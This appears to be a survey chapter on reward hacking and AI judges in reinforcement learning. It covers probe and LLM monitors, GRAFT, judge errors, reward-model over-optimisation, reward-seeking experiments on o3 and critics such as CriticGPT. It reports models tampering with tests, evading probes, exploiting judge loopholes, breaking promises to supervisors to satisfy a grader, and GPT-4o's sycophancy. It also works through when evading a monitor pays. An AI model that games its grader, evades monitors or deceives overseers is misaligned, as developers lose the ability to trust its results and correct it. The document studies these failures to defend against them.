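With the ordinary thresholded penalty, most coding runs still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's strength as its average size divided by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, and found that hacking became less common as strength increased (a correlation of −0.65). When the penalty was weak, the model kept hacking despite the occasional loss of reward.

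Stronger penalties also led to more evasion. For probes, a higher ratio correlated with a larger shift in the model's activations away from what the probe could detect, though more weakly (−0.24). In 40% of runs with the harshest setting, a proportional penalty with double weight, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and returned useless code that the probe did not flag.

The group-normalised advantage helps explain this odd result. When most attempts in a group receive a large penalty, an answer that earns almost no reward but avoids the penalty scores above the group's average. It gets a positive advantage, and the model learns to give more answers like it.

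False alarms can also teach a model to evade a probe. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never hacked, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its attempts at the task. By step 400 the probe flagged almost none, and the model's activations had shifted about half as much as in runs with hacking. This change was harmless in itself and made the probe more accurate on these attempts, but a developer who saw the alerts disappear could easily have concluded that the training had fixed a real problem.

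When flagged attempts are penalised, attempts that get past the monitor are rewarded relative to the rest of their group. Dropping flagged attempts removes this relative reward. In the runs described earlier, dropping them kept the model's activations from shifting when the monitor was a probe, but it did not stop hacking, because attempts that the probe missed still earned full reward.

Wong and colleagues also simulated a perfect monitor by using the true labels to drop every successful hack, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They counted an attempt as a hack only if the model tampered with the tests and its code was wrong. Attempts that combined tampering with a correct solution therefore stayed in, and training reinforced the tampering too. Unlike penalizing an attempt, dropping it doesn't teach the model what was wrong with it.

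#### What accuracy leaves out

The study's most informative comparison is between real monitors and simulated ones, which Wong and colleagues could build only because they knew which attempts were hacks. They flipped a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels to simulate monitors that were 90%, 70% or 50% accurate and whose mistakes followed no pattern. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or beat real probes and language models that were equally or more accurate before training, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving task performance.

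One reason is that the model can't change how often a simulated monitor catches it, so what matters is whether hacking pays on average. A hack in the coding environment earns 3.0 for apparently passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag costs 3.0. When hacking typically broke out, honest attempts solved about 35% of the problems. With a 90% accurate monitor, the average rewards are

- for hacking, 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8, and
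- for trying to solve the problem, 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

The last term in the second line is the reward lost to false alarms on honest attempts. Honest work still earns more reward than hacking, however much the model practices hacking. But with 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Making the monitor's errors random is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to hack. The monitor must also be accurate enough, or the penalty large enough, that honest attempts earn more reward.

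Against a real monitor, the model can increase its expected reward from hacking. If it learns a form of hacking that the monitor catches only half the time, that reward is 3.5 − 0.5 × 3.0, or 2.0, which honest work can no longer match. A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how easily this can happen. Wong and colleagues tested four language models as monitors. All four had similar accuracy on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The judged model solved 19.4% of problems honestly after training against GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training against the usual Qwen monitor. Letting the monitor reason before it answered helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

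Checking the result with a different judge helped only a little. Three other language models, whose verdicts were not used in training, lost 30 to 34 points of accuracy on attempts from the three runs described earlier, almost as much as the Qwen monitor. The model had learned to produce hacks that language models in general tend to miss. The estimates are rough (for GLM 5.1, the loss could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 48 points), and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have improved the results.

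They also found less hacking on easier problems. Without any monitor, all of the runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of the runs on an easier set. Group normalisation probably explains this. If fifteen honest attempts at a hard problem fail and a sixteenth attempt succeeds by hacking, the hack gets an advantage of 3.87. If eight of the honest attempts also succeed, the hack and the honest successes each get only 0.88.

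Combining easier problems, lower cut-offs, more capable language models and, for probes, dropping flagged responses worked well in some cases. With either kind of monitor, the rate of telling patients what they wanted to hear fell by more than 22 points, to about where it would have been without the loophole. For the biographies, the improved language-model monitor cut the hacking rate by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught about 30% of the invented biographies during training, although it had caught 68% of the bad examples in its own data. These results come from one small model with loopholes that the researchers understood completely, whereas a developer will often be looking for loopholes that nobody has found yet.

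### GRAFT: using a flag without changing the reward

Penalizing flagged attempts rewards evasion, because an attempt that escapes the monitor earns more than one that doesn't. Ward and colleagues designed their method, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), to avoid this. A flag determines only which of two added sets of weights an attempt updates. It doesn't change the reward, so the model gains nothing by avoiding a flag.

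The original weights stay frozen, and every layer gets a "retain" set and a "forget" set.

1. With both sets switched on, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the flawed reward scores them.
2. The monitor flags the attempts in which it detects cheating.
3. Unflagged attempts update both sets of new weights. Flagged attempts update only the forget set, with twice the usual force, so that the total push towards them stays about the same.
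4. In most of the experiments, the model also practises with the forget set switched off, so that the retain set learns to work alone. These practice tasks either offer no way to cheat or carry a penalty for detected cheating.

After training, the developer deletes the forget set. If the method has worked, it takes the cheating with it.

One of the small test environments shows how GRAFT differs from a penalty. The model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and a flaw in the reward gives it extra credit for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". A model trained with a penalty stops using "actually" and uses "indeed" all the time. With GRAFT, the model learns to use the rewarded words but doesn't learn which ones the monitor misses, and it loses most of the habit when the forget set is removed.

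In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model playing the arithmetic game cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion, always in the way the monitor could detect. Afterwards it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, below its initial rate of 4.7%, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than before training.

Surprisingly, undetected kinds of cheating disappeared too, even though unflagged attempts could update the weights that stayed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the detectable trick crowded out the others. Once most attempts in a group earn full reward by one trick, another trick that earns the same reward has almost no advantage, so training barely reinforces it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some of the smaller environments the model kept using undetectable tricks throughout training and still lost them when the forget set was deleted.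 The tricks may also all rely on some of the same features inside the model, and these may end up in the forget set, but the evidence for this is weak so far.

GRAFT doesn't always work. In a number-sorting task, the model learned to cheat in every attempt. No honest attempts remained to learn from, so deleting the forget set left a model no better at sorting. A penalty did slightly better there, because it discouraged cheating and allowed for honest attempts. In another task, swapping the words the monitor could detect with those it couldn't left the final model cheating about 60% of the time. The method therefore depends on the detected cheating being similar enough to the cheating the monitor misses.

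The reinforcement-learning experiments also used only small models, with 135 million and 8 billion parameters, on tasks that take a single reply. The monitors were simple rules whose blind spots the researchers had chosen, and the researchers picked the environments because penalties failed there. Ward and colleagues did try a 32-billion-parameter model on longer programming tasks, but it learned by imitation rather than reinforcement, from recorded attempts of which half contained cheating. When only a fifth of the cheating was labelled, GRAFT produced a model that never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to cheat. A model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30% of them under the same prompt. Without such a prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each result in this experiment came from a single training run.

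### Errors that follow a pattern

Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors and Ward and colleagues' blind spots both point to the distinction between random and systematic errors, which *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines. Errors are random if nothing about the task or the answer, other than whether the answer is right, affects the chance of a mistake. They are systematic if they follow a pattern, as when a judge passes any answer that contains a certain word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that word, but random errors have no such pattern for it to learn.

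Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. Suppose that a judge passes a share T of good attempts and a share F of bad ones. Good attempts then earn T on average and bad ones earn F, so the lead that good attempts have is

J = T − F.

A judge that gets a random 30% of its verdicts wrong passes 70% of good attempts and 30% of bad ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO still moves the model towards good answers as long as J is above zero, only more slowly. At zero, training favours neither good nor bad answers, and below zero it makes the model worse. They reproduced this threshold at zero by adding random errors to the scores of a model learning to write Python programs.

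A single error rate can't describe a judge's systematic errors, because the behaviour of the model being trained changes how often they occur. Egashira and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, using a judge that was perfect except for errors they had built in. When the judge rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved almost as much as usual. When it rejected everything in English, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese, so its progress was only delayed.

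Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the judge passed answers that were close but wrong, nearly every attempt was passing by about step 50. All the rewards in a group were then the same, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. When the judge passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the 7-billion-parameter model levelled off at 64% correct, compared with 86% under a perfect judge. When the word was "python", it ended at 0.6%.

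The two words had such different effects because the model put "Certainly" before mostly sound reasoning, whereas with "python" it wrote code and then made up the result. Egashira and colleagues measure this by taking the attempts that contain a pattern and averaging the advantage a perfect judge would have given them. If a common pattern has a negative average, rewarding it teaches the model to do worse. The judge's overall error rate is a poor predictor of this harm. In one test, they halved the range of near misses the judge accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The judge made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

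The rule that models can learn patterned errors but not random ones therefore holds up well as a statement about what is possible. It needs several qualifications before it can predict what will happen in a given training run, and Gupta and Joshi's survey gives most of them.

A pattern does harm only if the model finds it and gains from it. In one study, incomplete tests passed some wrong programs and raised the training score by 8.4 points, while performance on new problems barely changed. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

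Random errors can also harm training. One 7-billion-parameter model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of its rewards flipped, close to the 76% it scored with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still well above zero. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the original model, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Two judges with the same J can also affect training differently, because wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections.

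In one case, even completely random rewards, for which J was zero, appeared to help. They raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. The limit on the size of updates may have happened to strengthen useful behavior the model already had, or the model may have seen many of the test questions before. Models from other families gained little or got worse. This difference matters for the rest of the evidence because, of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

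All real judges make some systematic errors. The survey suggests that combining several judges reduces these errors less than a developer might hope, because judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. In one study, nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. Egashira and colleagues instead used a perfect judge for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the models that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, most of the models kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty judge and learned to give correct answers alongside it.

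## Reward models: judges that training optimises against

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons made by people, called labellers, because two labellers who disagree about whether a summary deserves six or eight out of ten can still agree that it is better than another. The reward model has to learn from these comparisons how to score any single answer, including answers that nobody has compared.

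### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of ranking. It gives each item a strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. As Lambert explains, developers usually write each strength as e to the power of a score r, so that the score can be any number, positive or negative. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then

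P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) ÷ (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

To get the scores, the developer takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns its activations at the end of the answer into one number. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer).

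The slope of this loss determines how hard each comparison pushes the two scores apart.

| Lead of the preferred answer | Predicted chance that people prefer it | Loss | Push to widen the lead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by three points barely changes it, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin has about twenty times the effect. Developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because with more passes the model starts to memorise them.

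Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself and can't serve as a pass mark. Because labellers compare answers to the same prompt, training also doesn't determine how a 7 for a poem compares with a 7 for a tax question.

The formula also cannot represent disagreement among labellers, because each answer gets only one score. If 60% of labellers prefer a frank reply and 40% a gentle one, the frank reply scores higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every labeller found the replies nearly equal and chose the frank one 60% of the time. In both cases, training pushes the judged model towards frankness with everybody.

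### Rubrics, written verdicts and scores for each step

A comparison doesn't record why one answer won. Some developers therefore use a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each, and have a language model check an answer against it. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor might give 5 points for explaining when to seek help, 4 for warning against aspirin and 3 for asking the child's age. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 8 points out of 12, for a reward of 0.67. The developer can see which criterion the answer missed, which is impossible with a score alone. However, the judged model gains nothing from good qualities that the rubric omits, and the grader can be wrong about any criterion. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes CHERRL, a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in rubric graders and measure how soon a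 model in training finds each one.

A generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning, and software extracts the score. Developers can give it new criteria in a prompt without retraining it. Some generative judges write a critique first, which makes them partly critics. The drawback is the compute they use, especially when they reason at length or when developers take a vote among several verdicts from the same judge.

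Even questions with known answers can need a language model as judge, because a simple program may not recognise that two formulas are equivalent. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge in *CompassVerifier*. They collected over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and discarded those on which small judges agreed, since these were too easy to teach the judge much. A stronger model labelled harder cases for training, and people labelled the ones still in dispute, mostly for testing. Liu and colleagues added many versions of the same formulas to stop the judge from rejecting correct answers over notation. They also added examples based on more than 20 kinds of judging mistake, which experts had found by checking 5,000 labelled cases. The judge can return "invalid" as well as "correct" and "incorrect", for example when the reference answer is wrong.

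Outcome and process reward models learn from different labels. Many outcome reward models give a probability of success at every token, but Lambert notes that each token's label still comes from the final answer. If two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right, even the tokens containing the mistakes are labelled as part of a correct solution. A process reward model learns from a label for each step, so it can give credit for five sound steps before an error in the sixth. But someone has to produce those step labels, and in 2025 Liu and colleagues considered process judges unstable and expensive, with no substantial advantage over outcome judges in reinforcement learning.

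### What a reward model learns by accident

Suppose labellers choose the longer answer in 65% of pairs, mostly because longer answers are more likely to be complete. A reward model can then reduce its loss by scoring the longer answer ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35), or 0.62, higher, without assessing completeness. Real reward models pick up many cues, some of them signs of quality and some accidental, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. An accidental cue may do little harm while the reward model scores ordinary answers, but in training the judged model learns to produce the cue without the quality that used to come with it.

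Training a judge can also make it easier to fool in ways that its accuracy doesn't reveal. Lyu and colleagues compared a small DeepSeek model with a mathematics verifier that other researchers had made by training it further. On ordinary answers, the verifier was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%, giving correct and incorrect answers equal weight. But the verifier also accepted one kind of meaningless answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and another kind on 61%, compared with 37%. Answers like these hardly ever occur in ordinary use, so they had almost no effect on the accuracy figures. It is unclear which cue the verifier had learned to rely on. In training on hard problems, the model being judged exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original in only one.

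OpenAI had a failure of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began restoring the previous version three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

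The release tests didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because, like the new reward, it relied on users' approval. OpenAI wrote its explanation within a week of the rollback and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

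### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall. Each score can be treated as true quality plus an error, and the answers with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score will be error on average. That alone would only slow the improvement. Quality falls if the answers that the reward model overrates most are also worse than the ones they replace, as when the model in Wong and colleagues' experiment filled its biographies with invented details.

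Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They could not afford enough human labels, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained smaller ones on its preferences. Then they optimised answers against a small reward model and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the results fitted two curves:

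- for picking the best of n answers, gold score = d(α − βd), and
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The constant α determines how quickly quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Each method has its own values. The first curve peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting value of zero when d is 5. A d of 2.5 is a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, choosing from more answers makes the chosen one worse. In these experiments, over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models, but it still occurred.

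These smooth curves describe averages and don't show which flaw in a judge will cause harm. More recent experiments, with language models as judges and a hidden check of whether answers are correct, often find more abrupt changes. Egashira and colleagues' models either stopped improving or collapsed, depending on which wrong answers the judge accepted. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, one kind of worthless answer could come to make up most of the model's output within a few dozen steps.

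### Which loophole a model finds first

A judge may have a dozen flaws, and a developer with time to fix only a few would like to know which of them training will exploit. Lyu and colleagues start from the fact that training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the judged model produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call the pattern's exposure:

exposure = share of the model's answers with the pattern × judge's false positive rate on it × answers per training step.

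In one run, 2.13% of the model's answers contained a certain pattern, the judge wrongly accepted the pattern on 61% of problems, and each step used 256 answers. The exposure was

0.0213 × 0.61 × 256 ≈ 3.33,

which means that the model could expect a little over three undeserved rewards per step at the start. A second pattern fooled the judge on 90% of problems but appeared in only 0.59% of answers, so its exposure was about 1.4. A developer who tested only the judge would have fixed the second pattern. The model exploited the first.

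All of these runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with a reference, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program recorded which answers were actually correct, but its results did not affect training. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns of answer that contained no real mathematical work, such as bare claims to be correct.

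The model wrote such answers unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, too rarely for it to learn them in a training run of this length. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples in an earlier stage of training. They rotated these shares among the patterns across three versions of the model so that they could separate the effect of how common a pattern was from the effect of how easily it fooled the judges.

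The main experiment consisted of 36 runs with seven judges. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all 12, the judge's false positive rate alone in 6, and the pattern's frequency alone in 2. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest frequency.

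The false positive rate was more useful for predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. If one picks an exploited and an unexploited pattern at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, the false positive rate 94%, and the judge's ordinary accuracy only 38%, which is worse than chance. A good enough judge did prevent the problem. One of the seven judges accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model never exploited that judge.

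Exposure also gave a rough idea of when exploitation would start. The fitted relation was

step of first exploitation ≈ 281 ÷ exposure^1.03,

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For the run in the worked example, it gave step 82, with a plausible range of 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had recorded this prediction before training. They did the same for five other runs with two planted patterns each, and the winner and the range were right every time.

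In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block one exploitable pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which of the remaining patterns would win in three of them. In the two runs that blocked the earlier winner, exploitation of another pattern started only slightly later than exploitation of the original had, by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts before this training. On easier problems, solved five to seven times in eight, even patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 never took hold. Group-normalised advantages probably explain much of this, because an undeserved reward carries about 2.6 times as much weight when few other attempts at the problem succeed. The two sets of problems also came from partly different sources, which may have contributed. This is a problem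 for developers because they have the most to gain from training on problems that the model usually fails.

Despite the method's perfect record, exposure at the start of training predicts only the first pattern the model exploits. In six runs, the model later took up a second pattern that the judge accepted more often. The researchers already knew about the patterns they tested, and exposure can't be calculated for a flaw that nobody has identified. The evidence also comes from one small model on one kind of task. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the examples in the earlier training stage of the main runs, but less than 4% in the runs with two patterns.

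Such lists are still necessary for newer judges. A 35-billion-parameter judge from 2026 rejected nearly every pattern but accepted one meaningless pattern on 84.7% of problems.

### Learning to pursue whatever the grader wants

A model can exploit a flaw in its judge without representing the judge. A more general strategy is to work out what the judge will reward and do that, even if users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They use "grader" for a reward model in training, a judge in a safety test or a monitor in deployment.

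*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. Whether a model is hacking depends on what it does, not why. A program that learns to steer a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking, although it has no concept of reward. A model that considers tampering with tests but decides against it because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, though it behaves exactly as the developers wanted.

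A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what developers want. Reading the chain of thought only sometimes helps to tell them apart. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number but also saw stray data suggesting that a grader would reward even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

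Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed. They took versions of o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, the two preferences were reversed. The measure is

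grader gap = rate of a behaviour when only the grader favours it − rate when only the other party favours it.

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. The two parties' preferences must be opposed because a model that learned only that graders like a certain coding style might adopt it on the assumption that users liked it too. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that the researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models may disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what they think the testers want.

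In one experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish the task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Without any invented documents, the late version already broke the promise at close to the higher rate. Most of the difference therefore came from the belief that honesty would be rewarded, which made it keep its promise more often.

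The gap also grew for choices with nothing at stake, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, but their preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified that party each time. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, had not learned to hack as thoroughly, and its gap changed much less.

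The o3 versions had no safety training, so the rates don't describe the model OpenAI released. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and in some settings the copies often failed to recall what the documents had taught them. The documents about one party may also have been more persuasive for reasons the researchers didn't notice.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the first reported replication on another model, found no effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The study was a single course project, and Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so it can't overturn the o3 result. But it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

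Evidence from Anthropic's models is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that an activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when the model had written nothing about grading. A model can be aware of a grader without obeying it, but suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

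### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The post uses "motivation" only to predict what a model will do and makes no claim about what goes on inside it. If a training run covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 1% of attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all of them.

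A simple case of the policy-gradient update shows what determines how fast such a habit spreads. If a share q of attempts shows the habit, and training can change only that share, the push towards the habit is proportional to

q(1 − q) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it).

With a reward advantage of 0.2, the push is about 0.002 when 1% of attempts show the habit and 0.05 when half do, so a rare habit spreads slowly at first. If honest work gets the same reward as reward-seeking, the advantage is zero, and training neither spreads the habit nor removes it. A perfect reward model would remove the incentive to seek reward at the expense of the task, but it would not remove a habit that was already there.

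*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to examine how variety in training affects this competition. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very unlikely at the start, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. How common reward-seeking becomes in a particular model also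 depends on how often the model reasons that way to begin with and how much reward it gains by doing so.

### What a high reward says about safety

A high reward is good evidence that a model has learned to satisfy its reward model. It is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe models are more likely to earn it than unsafe ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model puts its grader's approval ahead of its users' interests. If such a model and a well-intentioned one are both 95% likely to earn a high reward, seeing one leaves the chance at 20%. If the reward model has flaws that only the reward-seeker exploits, and a well-intentioned model is only 80% likely to score as high, the chance rises to

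(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 23%.

In that case, the high reward is slight evidence against safety.

Having the reward model score safety too helps if the judged model's problem is a bad habit, because training can penalise the habit. It may help less if the model is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a penalty may teach a reward-seeking model only that this grader gives this behaviour a low score, leaving the model as ready as before to do whatever the next grader seems to reward.

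## Critics: judges that explain what is wrong

A score of 0.3 can help train a model, but it doesn't show a programmer which line is faulty. A critic's comments can, and the programmer can check each one before acting on it. A critique can leave out a real fault or describe one that doesn't exist, and much of the work of building a critic is balancing these two errors.

### Training a critic

OpenAI's CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, but its design still shows clearly how to train a critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it from GPT-4 to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Given a question and an answer containing Python code, it quotes the passages it flags as faulty and comments on each.

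McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert faults into answers before people rated critiques of them. Using ordinary answers would have been simpler, but many contain no serious fault, and raters who don't know what is wrong with an answer can't easily tell which critique missed it.

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to add a subtle bug and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractor checks that an existing critic misses each one in at least one of three attempts.
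2. The contractor compares three model-written critiques of the altered answer with their own description. They rate each critique from 1 to 7 for catching the bug, covering other serious problems, avoiding invented or trivial ones, and overall helpfulness.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

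Critics trained only on unaltered answers did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more often without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model less accurate.

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. It invented fewer problems, but it also left out more real ones. To adjust this balance without retraining, the researchers added a search. For each answer, it samples 28 critiques, forcing the critic to quote passages it might otherwise have skipped, and keeps the critique with the highest value of

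reward model's score + bonus × number of passages quoted.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 1.4 and quotes five. With a bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Critiques selected with a larger bonus find more real bugs but also report more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because they would have had to repeat the data collection and training for each one.

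Newer critics can learn without human ratings. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to detect where an answer misreports a table. The model first imitated examples from a stronger model, and without this stage its output was malformed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for matching labels from Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it could also learn Claude's mistakes.

### What CriticGPT achieved

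The best-known result is that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs, but OpenAI's two accounts differ on what those critiques were compared with. The paper's abstract says they were compared with critiques written by people, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says they were compared with critiques written by ChatGPT.

The announcement attributes the preference partly to fewer trivial complaints and invented problems. That explanation fits a comparison with ChatGPT better than one with people, because in the paper, people's critiques contained far fewer of both than CriticGPT's. In either case, the 63% measures how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred, not how often they were correct.

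CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. When the contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques instead of working alone, they missed fewer serious problems. The edited critiques also contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, people reviewed the answer, and in 24% of cases they found a fault that substantially lowered its rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison probably overstates how much a critique helps a rater, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers. Some raters may also have believed false claims in the critiques.

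CriticGPT worked on short answers and could not open other files. Its successors are agents that can investigate a whole codebase. OpenAI did not test whether models trained on ratings made with CriticGPT's help wrote better code.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained its code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checks pull requests, which are changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the codebase. Most earlier model reviewers saw only the changed lines and sometimes a little of the surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's reviewer the whole repository and let it run code, so it can find other parts of the program that depend on a changed function and test whether a suspected failure happens.

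In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, GPT-5, given only the changed lines, found many important problems but raised many false alarms. A model trained specifically for code review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. It only comments, whereas the Auto-review system that Trębacz and colleagues built later approves or denies an agent's actions.

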